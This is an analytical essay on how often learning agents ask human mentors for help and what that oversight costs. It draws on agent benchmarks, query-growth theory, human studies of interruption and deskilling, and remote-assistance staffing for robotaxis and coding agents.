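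Only 24% of the 609 questions were about a requirement the user had left out, while 53% were about one the user had already stated and 23% were about neither. Some of the 53% were still useful, because some users wanted to approve an action before the agent took it.

Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting didn't improve its completion score on the rephrased requests. It asked 2.4 questions per task on average, but the score went from 0.434 to 0.421, a change well within the margin of error. The simulated users' answers may be part of the reason, since 78% of them added details that weren't in the original task and 9% contradicted it.

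*iPrefBench* (2026), a test for agents that operate a mobile phone, reports that agents did better when they asked more. By default, the best agent obtained only 44.3% of the information available solely from the user, and between 60% and 77% of the agents' questions were necessary. Adding a separate phase for questions raised both recall and task success, but a larger share of the questions were unnecessary. Whether more questions help therefore seems to depend on the task and the quality of the answers.

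*DelegationBench* (2026) examines single decisions about whether to act, ask for permission, ask for information or refuse. Ten models followed explicit rules about when to ask with 97.3% to 100% accuracy, but did worse when the limits of their authority were ambiguous. This suggests that designers can control much of an agent's asking by writing clearer instructions. The benchmark doesn't measure how many questions such rules would produce over a month of work.

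### From these units to the theorems

| Experiment | What it counts | Closest guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Trinh and colleagues, CoinRun | Share of steps spent asking | A constant rate, set by a threshold |
| Danesh and colleagues | Reward minus a price per query | None, but similar to the models with a price per question |
| Hoque and colleagues, LazyDAgger | Switches and human actions per episode | A per-episode limit on total burden |
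| Hoque and colleagues, ThriftyDAgger | Takeovers and human actions per episode | A constant target rate of takeovers |
| Hoque and colleagues, Fleet-DAgger | Reward per unit of time spent helping | A vanishing rate, if the return grows without limit |
| Trinh and colleagues, HiL-Bench | Recall and precision | None |
| Li and colleagues, PersonaCUABench | Questions per task, up to five | A per-episode cap |

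An agent with perfect scores on HiL-Bench would ask about 3.8 questions per task, no matter how many tasks it had done. This is reasonable because each task hides new facts that experience could not supply. The theorems about vanishing rates assume that the mentor's earlier answers eventually make later questions unnecessary. When the user's wishes are new each time, a designer can realistically limit the questions per task, but not make the rate vanish.

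Fleet-DAgger comes closest to testing whether the query rate vanishes. If the reward grows in proportion to the number of steps, the return on human effort is roughly inversely proportional to the query rate. Hoque and colleagues observed a rising return and interpret it as evidence that the robots learn when to stop asking for help. But the return can also rise for a long time when the query rate never vanishes. An agent that asks 1,000 questions early on and then asks on 1% of steps has completed about 9 steps per question after 10,000 steps and about 91 after a million, but the ratio never exceeds 100.

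### Telling $\log T$ from $\sqrt{T}$

Cohen and colleagues point out that the earlier experiments with active querying all used environments that restart, as do the robot and game experiments described here. Researchers could still measure how the query count grows if the agent kept learning from one episode to the next. The bigger obstacles are that some of these agents don't learn from the answers, others have a fixed target rate, and many runs are short.

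The total at a single horizon isn't enough to tell the two growth rates apart, because each formula contains an unknown constant. A total of 100 questions in 10,000 steps fits both $\sqrt{T}$ and $10.9\ln T$. After a million steps, the first formula gives 1,000 questions and the second gives about 150.

Counting the new questions each time the run doubles in length is more informative. If the total grows logarithmically, every doubling adds the same number of questions, while if it grows as $\sqrt{T}$, each doubling adds 41% more than the one before. A burst of questions at the start doesn't affect this comparison, as long as the burst ends before the first count.

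For example, researchers could compare steps 10,000 to 20,000 with steps 160,000 to 320,000. The later stretch would contain the same number of questions under $\ln T$, four times as many under $\sqrt{T}$, about 6.3 times as many under $T^{2/3}$, and 16 times as many at a constant rate. If the first stretch contains 10 questions, the later one should contain about 10 under $\ln T$ or about 40 under $\sqrt{T}$, a difference that chance would rarely obscure. Separating $\sqrt{T}$ from $T^{2/3}$ by two standard errors would take about 24 questions in the first stretch.

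These figures assume that questions arrive independently. If they come in bursts of ten, each burst provides only about as much evidence as one independent question, so the first stretch would need about 100 questions. An agent that asks with probability $1/t$ asks only about 0.7 questions per doubling of $t$, so researchers would have to combine about 15 runs to see ten questions in each stretch.

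At one step per second, 320,000 steps take 3.7 days. An agent whose total number of questions grows as $\sqrt{T}$, and who asks ten in the first stretch, would ask about 137 in total. A few people working in shifts could answer them, so the test doesn't require a simulated mentor.

The environment is harder to design because it has to keep producing new situations in which old answers are partly useful. Running the restaurant imitator for longer would show little about how the number of queries grows, because there are only three clients to learn about. A series of tasks with unrelated hidden facts would produce a constant query rate even for an ideal agent. The result would describe only one agent in one environment, whereas the theorems cover every environment that meets their assumptions.

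The agent must also keep every answer and have no cap or target rate on its queries. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm would need separate runs with different planned lengths, because it asks random questions with a constant probability within each run.

No finite run can show that the query rate vanishes or that the total number of queries is bounded. Even if the agent made no queries between steps 160,000 and 320,000, a constant rate of one query per 53,000 steps would be consistent with the data at the 95% level. Over a billion steps, that rate would produce about 19,000 queries.

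## Human studies: what an interruption costs and how well rare questions are answered

The formula with three charges used made-up times for the porter's interruptions, answers and time on call. Psychologists and doctors have measured similar quantities in real people, though rarely in people who answer a learning agent's questions. Their experiments are also relevant to the guarantees' assumption that the mentor answers equally well however rarely questions come.

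### Finding one's place again

In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick, 2014), 300 students repeated a cycle of seven steps, each a simple choice such as whether a character was red or yellow. The steps' initials spelled "unravel", so the students knew the order well. About every six steps, the screen changed and they had to type a few characters before carrying on.

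After interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds, students went to the wrong step 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% on later steps. After interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds, the figures were 4.3% and 2.0%. The effect lasted only one step. Students were no worse at making the choice within a step, so they seem to have lost their place rather than their general concentration.

Participants lost little time. The first step after the longer interruptions took 3.04 seconds instead of 2.73, and the shorter interruptions caused no detectable delay. In a similar experiment with 42 people, *Opportune moments for task interruptions* (2025) found delays of 0.49 to 0.64 seconds, depending on when the interruption came.

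These delays are far below the minute assumed for each of the porter's interruptions. If each interruption took two seconds, the interruptions from the robot that asked 1,000 separate questions would take 33 minutes of the porter's time instead of 16.7 hours. But the students only had to remember their place in a short list. A porter may have to put down a parcel and walk to the robot, and a doctor halfway through planning a treatment has much more to reconstruct. People often forget to return to the interrupted task, as *Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts* (2023) points out, and measures of resumption time leave those cases out.

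Mistakes in the mentor's own work could be a bigger burden than the delay. If an interruption raises the chance of a mistake by four percentage points, as the longer ones did, and a mistake takes ten minutes to fix, the interruption adds an average of 24 seconds of repair time. The effect on mistakes depends on the work. *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process* found that an interruption had no overall effect on how good people's choices were.

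The evidence is mixed on whether interruptions increase stress. Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, found that people finished interrupted tasks faster and equally well, but with more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort. Marsh (2010), in *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time*, reports that interrupted tasks took longer, with no effect on stress. Mark and colleagues' result fits the robot experiment in which ten supervisors reported less frustration with fewer interruptions. If their result holds for mentors, a hospital that checked only how much work its porters finished would miss part of the burden.

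### One long interruption or several short ones

If interruptions were equally disruptive however long they lasted, an agent should always save up its questions and ask them together. The evidence on whether they are is mixed. In the 2025 experiment on timing, the length of the interruption made no difference to the delay. But in *The Impact of a Mnemonic Acronym on Learning* (2019), 19 people took 4.2 seconds to resume a task after long interruptions and 2.1 seconds after short ones. In the experiments by Altmann and colleagues, errors rose by 2.3 percentage points for the shorter interruptions and 4.0 for the longer ones, roughly in proportion to their length.

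So part of an interruption's burden is probably fixed, and part depends on its length. Grouping questions still helps if the burden grows more slowly than the number of questions. For example, if a batch lengthens a short interruption enough to double the resumption time, it saves time when it contains more than two questions. None of these experiments compared a batch with the same questions asked one at a time, so this is an inference.

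Grouping questions is riskier when the mentor's other work keeps changing. In *Resuming a Dynamic Task Following Increasingly Long Interruptions* (2021), 110 people tracked moving dots on a screen. The longer the interruption, the fewer dots they could still identify. After a 30-second interruption, they identified 2.53 dots correctly on average, compared with 2.08 expected from guessing. A mentor who is also directing traffic would be better off with several short questions than one long batch.

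The frequency of interruptions also matters. In *Opposite effects of interruption frequency on performance*, Radović, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) gave 89 people a five-step task and varied how often a second task interrupted it. The table compares the least and most interrupted groups.

| | 24 interruptions | 214 interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the first step after an interruption | 2.34 s | 1.68 s |
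| Wrong step after an interruption | 13.7% | 4.0% |
| Time per step in tasks without interruptions | 1.05 s | 1.46 s |

A rare interruption was about three times as likely to cause a slip as a frequent one, but rare interruptions still led to fewer slips in total, roughly 3 compared with 9. Radović and colleagues think that people who expect interruptions prepare for them, which makes resuming easier but slows everything else. The most interrupted group took 39% longer per step even when nothing interrupted them. For a mentor, that slowdown would be part of the standby cost, and it would shrink as questions became rarer. The formula leaves this out because its charge for each step on call is constant.

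Earlier studies disagree about how the frequency of interruptions affects work, partly because they measured different things. According to Radović and colleagues, Speier and colleagues (1999) interrupted problem-solving tasks either 4 or 12 times and found that people worked more slowly and made more errors overall with 12 interruptions. This could be true even if each interruption does less harm when there are more of them.

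### Taking over at short notice

Researchers have studied readiness most directly in automated driving, where a car may suddenly hand control back to the driver. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, with 4,556 participants in total, nearly all in simulators. Drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to brake, steer or press a button. Averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

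Many of the studies compared two conditions directly.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Second takeover instead of first | 1.00 s faster |
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 s slower |
| Able to anticipate the request | 0.54 s faster |
| Alert by sound instead of only on a display | 1.41 s faster |

The last three figures each come from five or fewer studies. Conditions that slowed drivers on average also made their times vary more, so a designer who planned for the average would leave too little time for many drivers.

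The first takeover is the closest thing to a rare request in these comparisons. But the driver has not yet had such a request in the experiment, so the extra second may be due to inexperience. The comparison doesn't establish whether a driver whose last takeover was a year ago reacts like a beginner.

A delay of one or two seconds hardly matters for a robot that can wait at a junction, but a car at 120 kilometres per hour travels about 90 metres in the average takeover time and another 33 metres for each extra second. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier review by Radlmayr and Bengler, which concluded that drivers with more time took over more slowly but better.

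These results suggest that the burden of being on standby depends on how quickly the agent needs an answer. If it can wait a minute, the mentor can read, use a phone or perhaps even sleep. If it needs an answer within three seconds, the mentor has to stay awake with their hands free, and can do little other work. This requirement holds however rare the questions are, unless the agent is designed to pause safely.

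The driving studies also suggest how much sooner a mentor could respond by watching continuously. Drivers who had to monitor the road took over in 2.14 seconds on average, compared with 2.80 seconds for those who were free to look away. The difference persisted when Zhang and colleagues accounted for urgency, type of alert and other activities. For most tasks, saving two-thirds of a second is a small benefit given that it requires the mentor's full attention.

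Alerts recover some of that time. Zhang and colleagues found that they made takeovers 0.58 seconds faster on average. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, estimates a much larger reduction of 64.7%. Both analyses support having an agent ask rather than expecting its mentor to notice a problem.

### Missing what seldom appears

People tend to overlook things they rarely encounter. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage search in which people were four times as likely to miss a weapon or other target when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did. Training doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports that radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible to it, and that drivers notice road hazards less often when hazards are rare.

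Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People could tell rare targets from other things about as well as common ones, but they required more evidence before reporting a rare target. This shift was very large, at 1.8 standard deviations, but that is probably an overestimate because smaller studies tended to find larger shifts and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

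The shift was also larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. This feedback constantly confirmed that nothing was there. A mentor often won't find out for weeks whether an answer was right, if at all, so experiments without feedback are the better guide.

One such experiment, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), suggests a different cause. In it, 60 people searched 1,420 screens for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared on 10% of screens for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the screens, participants said whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference between the groups. That would make boredom the main problem, and a mentor who gets one question a day has no long search session in which to become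 bored.

These results apply most directly to a mentor who watches the agent and steps in, the alternative that Cohen and colleagues considered for their cautious agents. As the agent improves, its mistakes become rarer and this mentor becomes more likely to miss each one. The mistakes may also be brief. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts older vigilance experiments, which used fleeting signals, with medical screening, in which the image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. The screening experiments may therefore understate how hard it is to watch a highly reliable machine.

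A mentor who waits for questions doesn't have to search for the moment when help is needed, because the agent does that. If the agent fails to ask, the mentor's alertness makes no difference. The CoinRun agent, for example, often didn't ask for help until it had missed the coin. Even when the agent does ask, the rare-target effect can influence the mentor's answers. Suppose a doctor answers 1,000 questions about spots on X-rays, and only 20 of the spots need a referral. The doctor pays attention to each question but may still come to expect that the next spot is harmless.

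The share of questions with an unusual answer matters here, and it doesn't have to fall with the query rate. An agent that learned to ask only about doubtful spots would ask less often, and a larger share of its questions would need a referral. Plaut and colleagues' agent could have the opposite effect, because many of its questions are random checks on cases it would have handled correctly. If referrals are rare among those cases, they will also be rare among the questions.

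The known remedies add to the mentor's work. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reviews an attempt to reduce the low-prevalence effect in seven ways. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also produced more false alarms. In breast screening, artificial test cases were no better than having two people check every image, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Having a second mentor answer each of an agent's questions would double the number of answers but not change the query count.

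### Skills that mentors stop using

A mentor who hands most of a task to an agent may also get worse at it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this among 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. The clinics had introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during a bowel examination, and used it on some days but not others.

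The team compared examinations done without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. This fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the team adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

The study can't rule out other causes, because it compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors to use the software. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per examination hardly changed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. A review, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), found no other direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians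 after they used AI.

A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with similar software. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the period and 27.2% after it. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the change was not significant after adjustment.

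Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results differ because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Skill loss might therefore be temporary. But the Norwegian result doesn't exclude a modest lasting loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors extends to a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study.

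Detection software may even help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees who learned with it performed better in their later examinations, but they studied only six doctors.

These doctors kept examining patients and made the final judgement themselves, so the studies are about relying on a machine's hints. A mentor could lose far more practice. If an agent takes one step per second and makes $\ln T$ queries in its first $T$ steps, a doctor who read X-rays only for this agent would average about one query every three years over the three decades after the first day. The colonoscopy studies can't establish how good that doctor's answers would be, but they probably understate the risk. The risk would be much lower for a doctor who also read X-rays for other patients every day.

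### Fewer answers, each less reliable

As the mentor receives fewer queries per month, each answer may therefore become slower or less reliable, even though the total burden falls. In the baggage example, if the number of targets among 1,000 bags falls from 500 to 10 and the miss rate quadruples, the number of missed targets still falls by 92%. In general, halving the number of questions reduces the number of wrong answers unless the error rate at least doubles.

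However, the total number of wrong answers may be the wrong thing to count, because an agent that asks few questions relies heavily on each answer. In the elimination method, a single wrong answer permanently rules out the mentor's true policy. If an agent with 16 candidates needs all 15 of its possible questions, the chance of at least one wrong answer is 14% when the mentor errs on 1% of answers and 46% when the mentor errs on 4%.

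Asking three mentors each question and following the majority would reduce the 46% to about 7%, if the mentors err independently and there are only two possible actions. It would also triple the number of answers. The improvement would be smaller if the mentors made the same mistakes, which might happen if all three had lost practice at the same task.

The proofs don't capture this trade-off, because they treat the mentor's policy as fixed. If mentors get worse when they are rarely asked, the agent could match the current mentor perfectly and still do worse than the mentor would have done at the start. Its regret would be zero if it were measured against the mentor's current, worse policy.

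A hospital could keep its mentors in practice by giving them cases to work through between the agent's questions. If ten cases a month were enough and each took 20 seconds, this would take 40 minutes a year. Harder skills would need far more time, and the colonoscopy studies don't measure how much practice is enough. On any regular schedule, total practice time grows in proportion to the length of the run, even if the agent never asks another question.

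## Deployed systems: how many people stay on call

Companies that run driverless vehicles already pay people to be available around the clock to answer queries from the vehicles. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, has published how many of these people are on duty, but neither it nor its competitors will disclose how often the vehicles send queries.

### What a remote assistant does

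In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how people assist their vehicles remotely. They described much the same arrangement. When a vehicle meets something ambiguous, it sends a request to an operations centre. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, gives the example of an unusual road closure. A remote assistant looks at the scene and confirms the vehicle's plan, supplies a missing fact or suggests a path. The driving software then decides whether to act on the advice. Tesla's assistants can also take direct control as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour.

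Each request is a query, and the assistant is a mentor whom the agent may overrule. The agent doesn't catch every bad answer. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus after relying on an assistant's incorrect information.

In its reply to Markey, Waymo wrote that its vehicles may send a request even when the software could confidently proceed, and that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an assistant responds. A count of requests would therefore overstate the number of answers, though assistants may already have started looking at some of the requests the software resolves.

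### Seventy people for 3,000 vehicles

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 vehicles. The fleet was then driving over four million miles and providing over 400,000 rides a week. Keeping 70 people on duty at all times takes 11,760 hours a week, so each hour of duty covered about 34 rides and 340 miles. This works out to about 106 seconds of duty time per ride, averaged over all rides, including those in which the vehicle asked nothing.

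Keeping one seat filled around the clock takes 4.2 people who each work 40 hours a week. Seventy seats therefore need about 294 people, before allowing for holidays, training and breaks.

These figures give only a loose upper limit on the number of questions. If each answer took 20 seconds and all 70 assistants were always busy, they would answer 12,600 requests an hour, or about five per ride and one every 1.9 miles. The true number is probably much lower, because some of the 70 deal with collisions and towing, and the others need spare time for busy periods. But the ratio of assistants to vehicles doesn't show whether vehicles request help every few miles or every few hundred.

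Older ratios of staff to vehicles were much higher. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since loosened the rule, according to a commentary reproduced in Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*. *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis* (Guillaud, 2026) cites a 2024 New York Times investigation that found 1.5 support workers per vehicle at Cruise, another American robotaxi company. That would amount to about one person on duty per three vehicles if the figure counted everyone on the payroll. If it counted only people on duty, Cruise used about 64 times as many per vehicle as Waymo did in 2026. These ratios cover different companies and different kinds of staff, so comparing them doesn't measure how fast any one system learned.

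Waymo's own figure is also becoming outdated. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reports that the company served six cities in February 2026 and 13 metropolitan areas by September. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 rides in California alone that September. That is about 357,000 a week, nearly as many as the whole fleet provided a week in February.

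### Paying for readiness

Remote assistants can do little else while they wait. May Mobility keeps their phones out of reach, blocks general web browsing, and gives them a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour day or night shifts in a room where the company restricts irrelevant conversation. In the formula with three charges, the standby charge is therefore close to a full wage, and the charge for an interruption is close to zero because the assistant has no other task to return to.

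The company also pays an assistant the same wage whether they answer three requests in an hour or a hundred. An extra request therefore adds almost no cost until the company needs another person to handle them. Its labor cost depends on how many people it keeps on duty, which depends on how many requests arrive at once.

Keeping assistants in practice adds a further charge. Waymo recertifies every one of them every six months, however many requests they have handled.

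### When copies share what they learn

Waymo wrote that requests "do not grow in a 1-1 ratio with vehicle miles", because better software has lowered the number of requests per mile. A falling query rate is a weaker result than a vanishing one, since it could level off above zero.

 

Motional, another robotaxi developer, reports that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 were about unusual static obstacles, compared with about 6% by early 2026. If the number of other requests stayed the same, the total fell by about 89%. If the number of obstacle requests stayed the same, the total grew to about 15 times its 2022 level. The percentages alone don't show which happened, although Motional attributes the change to better lane-changing and avoidance.

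Motional also turns the paths that its assistants have reviewed into training data for the whole fleet. This kind of sharing can matter more than how fast a single agent learns. Suppose $M$ copies of an agent each take $T$ steps, and each copy asks $\sqrt{T}$ questions. If they learn separately, people answer

$$M\sqrt{T}$$

questions. If every copy can use every answer at once, the fleet resembles one agent that has taken $MT$ steps, and the count can be as low as

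$$\sqrt{MT}.$$

If the number of questions grows as the square root of the number of steps, 10,000 copies running a million steps each ask 10 million questions when they learn separately and 100,000 when they pool what they learn. For $M$ copies, pooling reduces the total by a factor of $\sqrt{M}$, which is 100 here. Other growth rates give very different savings for the same fleet.

| Questions from one copy | 10,000 separate copies | 10,000 copies that share every answer |
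|---|---|---|
| 1% of steps | 100 million | 100 million |
| $T^{2/3}$ | 100 million | 4.6 million |
| $\sqrt{T}$ | 10 million | 100,000 |
| $\ln T$ | 138,000 | 23 |
| Cap of 500 | Up to 5 million | Up to 500 |

Sharing doesn't help in the first row because each question concerns something new. In the last row, a cap that seems strict for one agent still allows five million questions in total if each copy has its own cap.

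The shared figures assume ideal sharing. Copies that act at the same moment can't use one another's answers, so all 10,000 might ask at the first step, which exceeds the 23 questions in the $\ln T$ row. Delays in sharing increase the number further. If copies take one step per second and share their answers only at the end of each day, each asks about 294 questions on the first day under $\sqrt{T}$. The fleet then asks 2.9 million questions that day, or 29 times the ideal total for the whole run. Sharing also helps only when an answer applies to other copies' situations, and a confirmation about one blocked lane may be useless in another city.

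### From lifetime totals to questions per hour

A manager scheduling staff needs to know how many questions arrive each hour. At one step per second, a million steps take 11.6 days. The next table assumes that all copies start together, that the total number of questions each copy asks over $T$ steps follows $\sqrt{T}$, and that each answer takes 20 seconds.

| | Separate copies | Copies that share every answer |
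|---|---|---|
| Questions in the first hour | 600,000 | 6,000 |
| People fully occupied in the first hour | 3,333 | 33 |
| Questions in the last hour | 18,000 | 180 |
| People fully occupied in the last hour | 100 | 1 |

A separate copy asks 1,000 questions over its lifetime, which take 5.6 hours to answer. The fleet needs thousands of people on the first morning and 100 at the end, which can't be worked out from that total alone.

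These numbers are averages, so a manager also needs some spare people on call. If requests arrive independently and occupy 100 people on average, 120 people can answer immediately about 98% of the time. If requests occupy one person on average, achieving the same rate takes three people. Large fleets therefore need proportionally fewer spare people, which supports the proposal that many instances of BoMAI could share a mentor.

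This advantage disappears when requests have a common cause. Suppose a single event once a month makes 800 vehicles ask questions within the same five minutes. In the shared fleet's last hour, about 130,000 questions arrive a month, so the event adds only 0.6% to the count. But answering those 800 requests within the five minutes takes 53 more people. As with an agent that saves its questions for long bursts, the query rate barely reflects the event.

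### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo had such an event on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Its vehicles treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send an assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, and wait for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. Some of the waiting vehicles added to the congestion.

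According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, some lights failed as early as noon, but the vehicles had no notable trouble for several hours. Requests rose well above their usual volume at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 vehicles spent time in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. The vehicle drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and staff retrieved it after the rest. The total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so it overstates the effect of the backlog.

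Averaged over the day, the extra work was small. If each of 7,000 crossings had needed one 20-second answer, the answers would have taken 39 hours, while the 70 assistants on duty between noon and 11 pm work a combined 770 hours. But the requests came close together, the assistants also serve other cities, and each may handle only the types of request they have certified for.

Delays can grow quickly when requests arrive faster than assistants can handle them. If ten assistants are available and each takes 30 seconds to confirm a crossing, together they can handle 1,200 requests an hour. At 1,000 requests an hour, the average wait is under ten seconds. At 1,500, the queue grows by 300 an hour. After half an hour, 150 vehicles are waiting and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach an assistant.

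Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Tesla (2026) told the same regulator that Waymo had received more requests than it could answer, and that Tesla's own cars had completed every ride. Tesla is a competitor, and its service used driver-assistance systems, which require a human driver, so the comparison is weak evidence about remote assistance.

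More staff would not have solved every problem. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants may need to free them in a particular order. That is hard if the system handles each vehicle's request separately. On 4 July 2026, traffic after a fireworks display stranded dozens of Waymo vehicles in San Francisco. Remote assistants could not recharge the vehicles that, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026), ran out of power and needed towing.

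Companies can also reduce the peak workload. Since the blackout, Waymo has added alerts for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to mark a whole region as having lost power, so that one person's decision can replace many separate confirmations. The robotaxi company Zoox monitors its assistants' workload and offers fewer rides if they become overloaded. Aurora designs its trucks to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody replies. Each measure moves part of the burden from the mentor to passengers or customers, who wait longer or get no service.

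### Software agents and their users

A software agent usually has one user instead of a pool of assistants, so the user is both customer and mentor. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied Claude Code, the company's programming agent. In 500,000 interactive sessions, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest ones.

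A further sample of 500,000 completed turns shows why turns ended. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

| Why the agent stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
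| To get approval before acting | 11% |

The first, third and fourth reasons account for 60% of stops. Most of those stops probably concern facts or wishes specific to the task, so experience is unlikely to make the query rate vanish, as with the hidden requirements in HiL-Bench.

As users gain experience, they more often let the agent run without approving its actions, from about 20% of sessions for those with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rise over a similar range, from 5% of turns for users with around ten sessions to about 9%. Anthropic concludes that new users check each action in advance, while experienced ones let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

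The two trends affect the user's workload very differently. Suppose there are 100 sessions, each with 20 actions and ten turns, and users approve every action unless they have turned approvals off. New users then give 1,600 approvals and make 50 interruptions, while experienced users give 1,200 approvals and make 90 interruptions. Human inputs fall by 22%, even if the agent is the same. This total leaves out the time experienced users spend watching, which is a form of standby.

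In a later study of about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. That figure doesn't separate time spent watching, answering questions, and giving new instructions, but it suggests that many users stay nearby for much of the working week.

Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is better evidence of real improvement, because people intervened less and got better results. It doesn't show that people did less work in total, though. If the number of sessions doubled, as Claude Code's user base did between January and mid-February 2026, total interventions would rise by 22%.

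Cursor, which makes a rival programming tool, reports on a mode in which a second program reviews risky actions. The reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks and sends the agent an explanation, so that the agent can try another approach before the tool interrupts the user. The tool interrupts the user at least once in about 7% of chats. Anthropic's 5% to 9% is the share of turns in which the user interrupts the agent, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

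### Reading a falling rate

Companies decide which field data to publish. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that when Californian officials first asked how many vehicles had stalled in the blackout, Waymo declined to answer, citing trade secrets. It released the number three weeks later. In its reply to Markey, Waymo also argued that the raw number of requests is not material to understanding how well its software performs. The number is essential for working out how much its assistants do, even if Waymo is right about the software.

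A rate per mile also depends on which miles the company counts. Hubbard reports that Waymo now drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger. Suppose a vehicle asks one question per ten-mile ride and none when empty. If the empty distance per ride grows from two miles to ten, questions per mile fall by 40%, although every ride still produces one. A change of roads can also shift the rate. Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026) reports that Waymo temporarily restricted its freeway driving in November 2026 after a Californian ban. If freeway miles prompt fewer questions than city miles, the rate will rise even if the software stays the same.

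The rule for when a car asks for help can also change. Waymo introduced its confirmation checks for dark traffic signals "out of an abundance of caution" early in its deployment, and is now adjusting them to suit a larger fleet. The 7,000 successful crossings suggest that many of the checks were unnecessary, but part of any later fall in requests will still be due to the company's decision to accept fewer checks.

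Users of software agents make the same kind of decision when they turn approvals off. Anthropic also used Claude to classify individual actions taken through its public API. People appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. If so, the share of steps that involve a person can shrink as tasks get longer because people run out of patience, even if the agent has learned nothing.

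A company could test whether its software asks for help less often because it has learned or because the rule for asking has become more tolerant. It would replay the same recorded situations through the old and new versions, using the same rule for both. If the new version asked less often and chose at least as well, the drop would reflect a better agent. The company would still need a separate record of its busiest hours to decide how many people to keep on duty.
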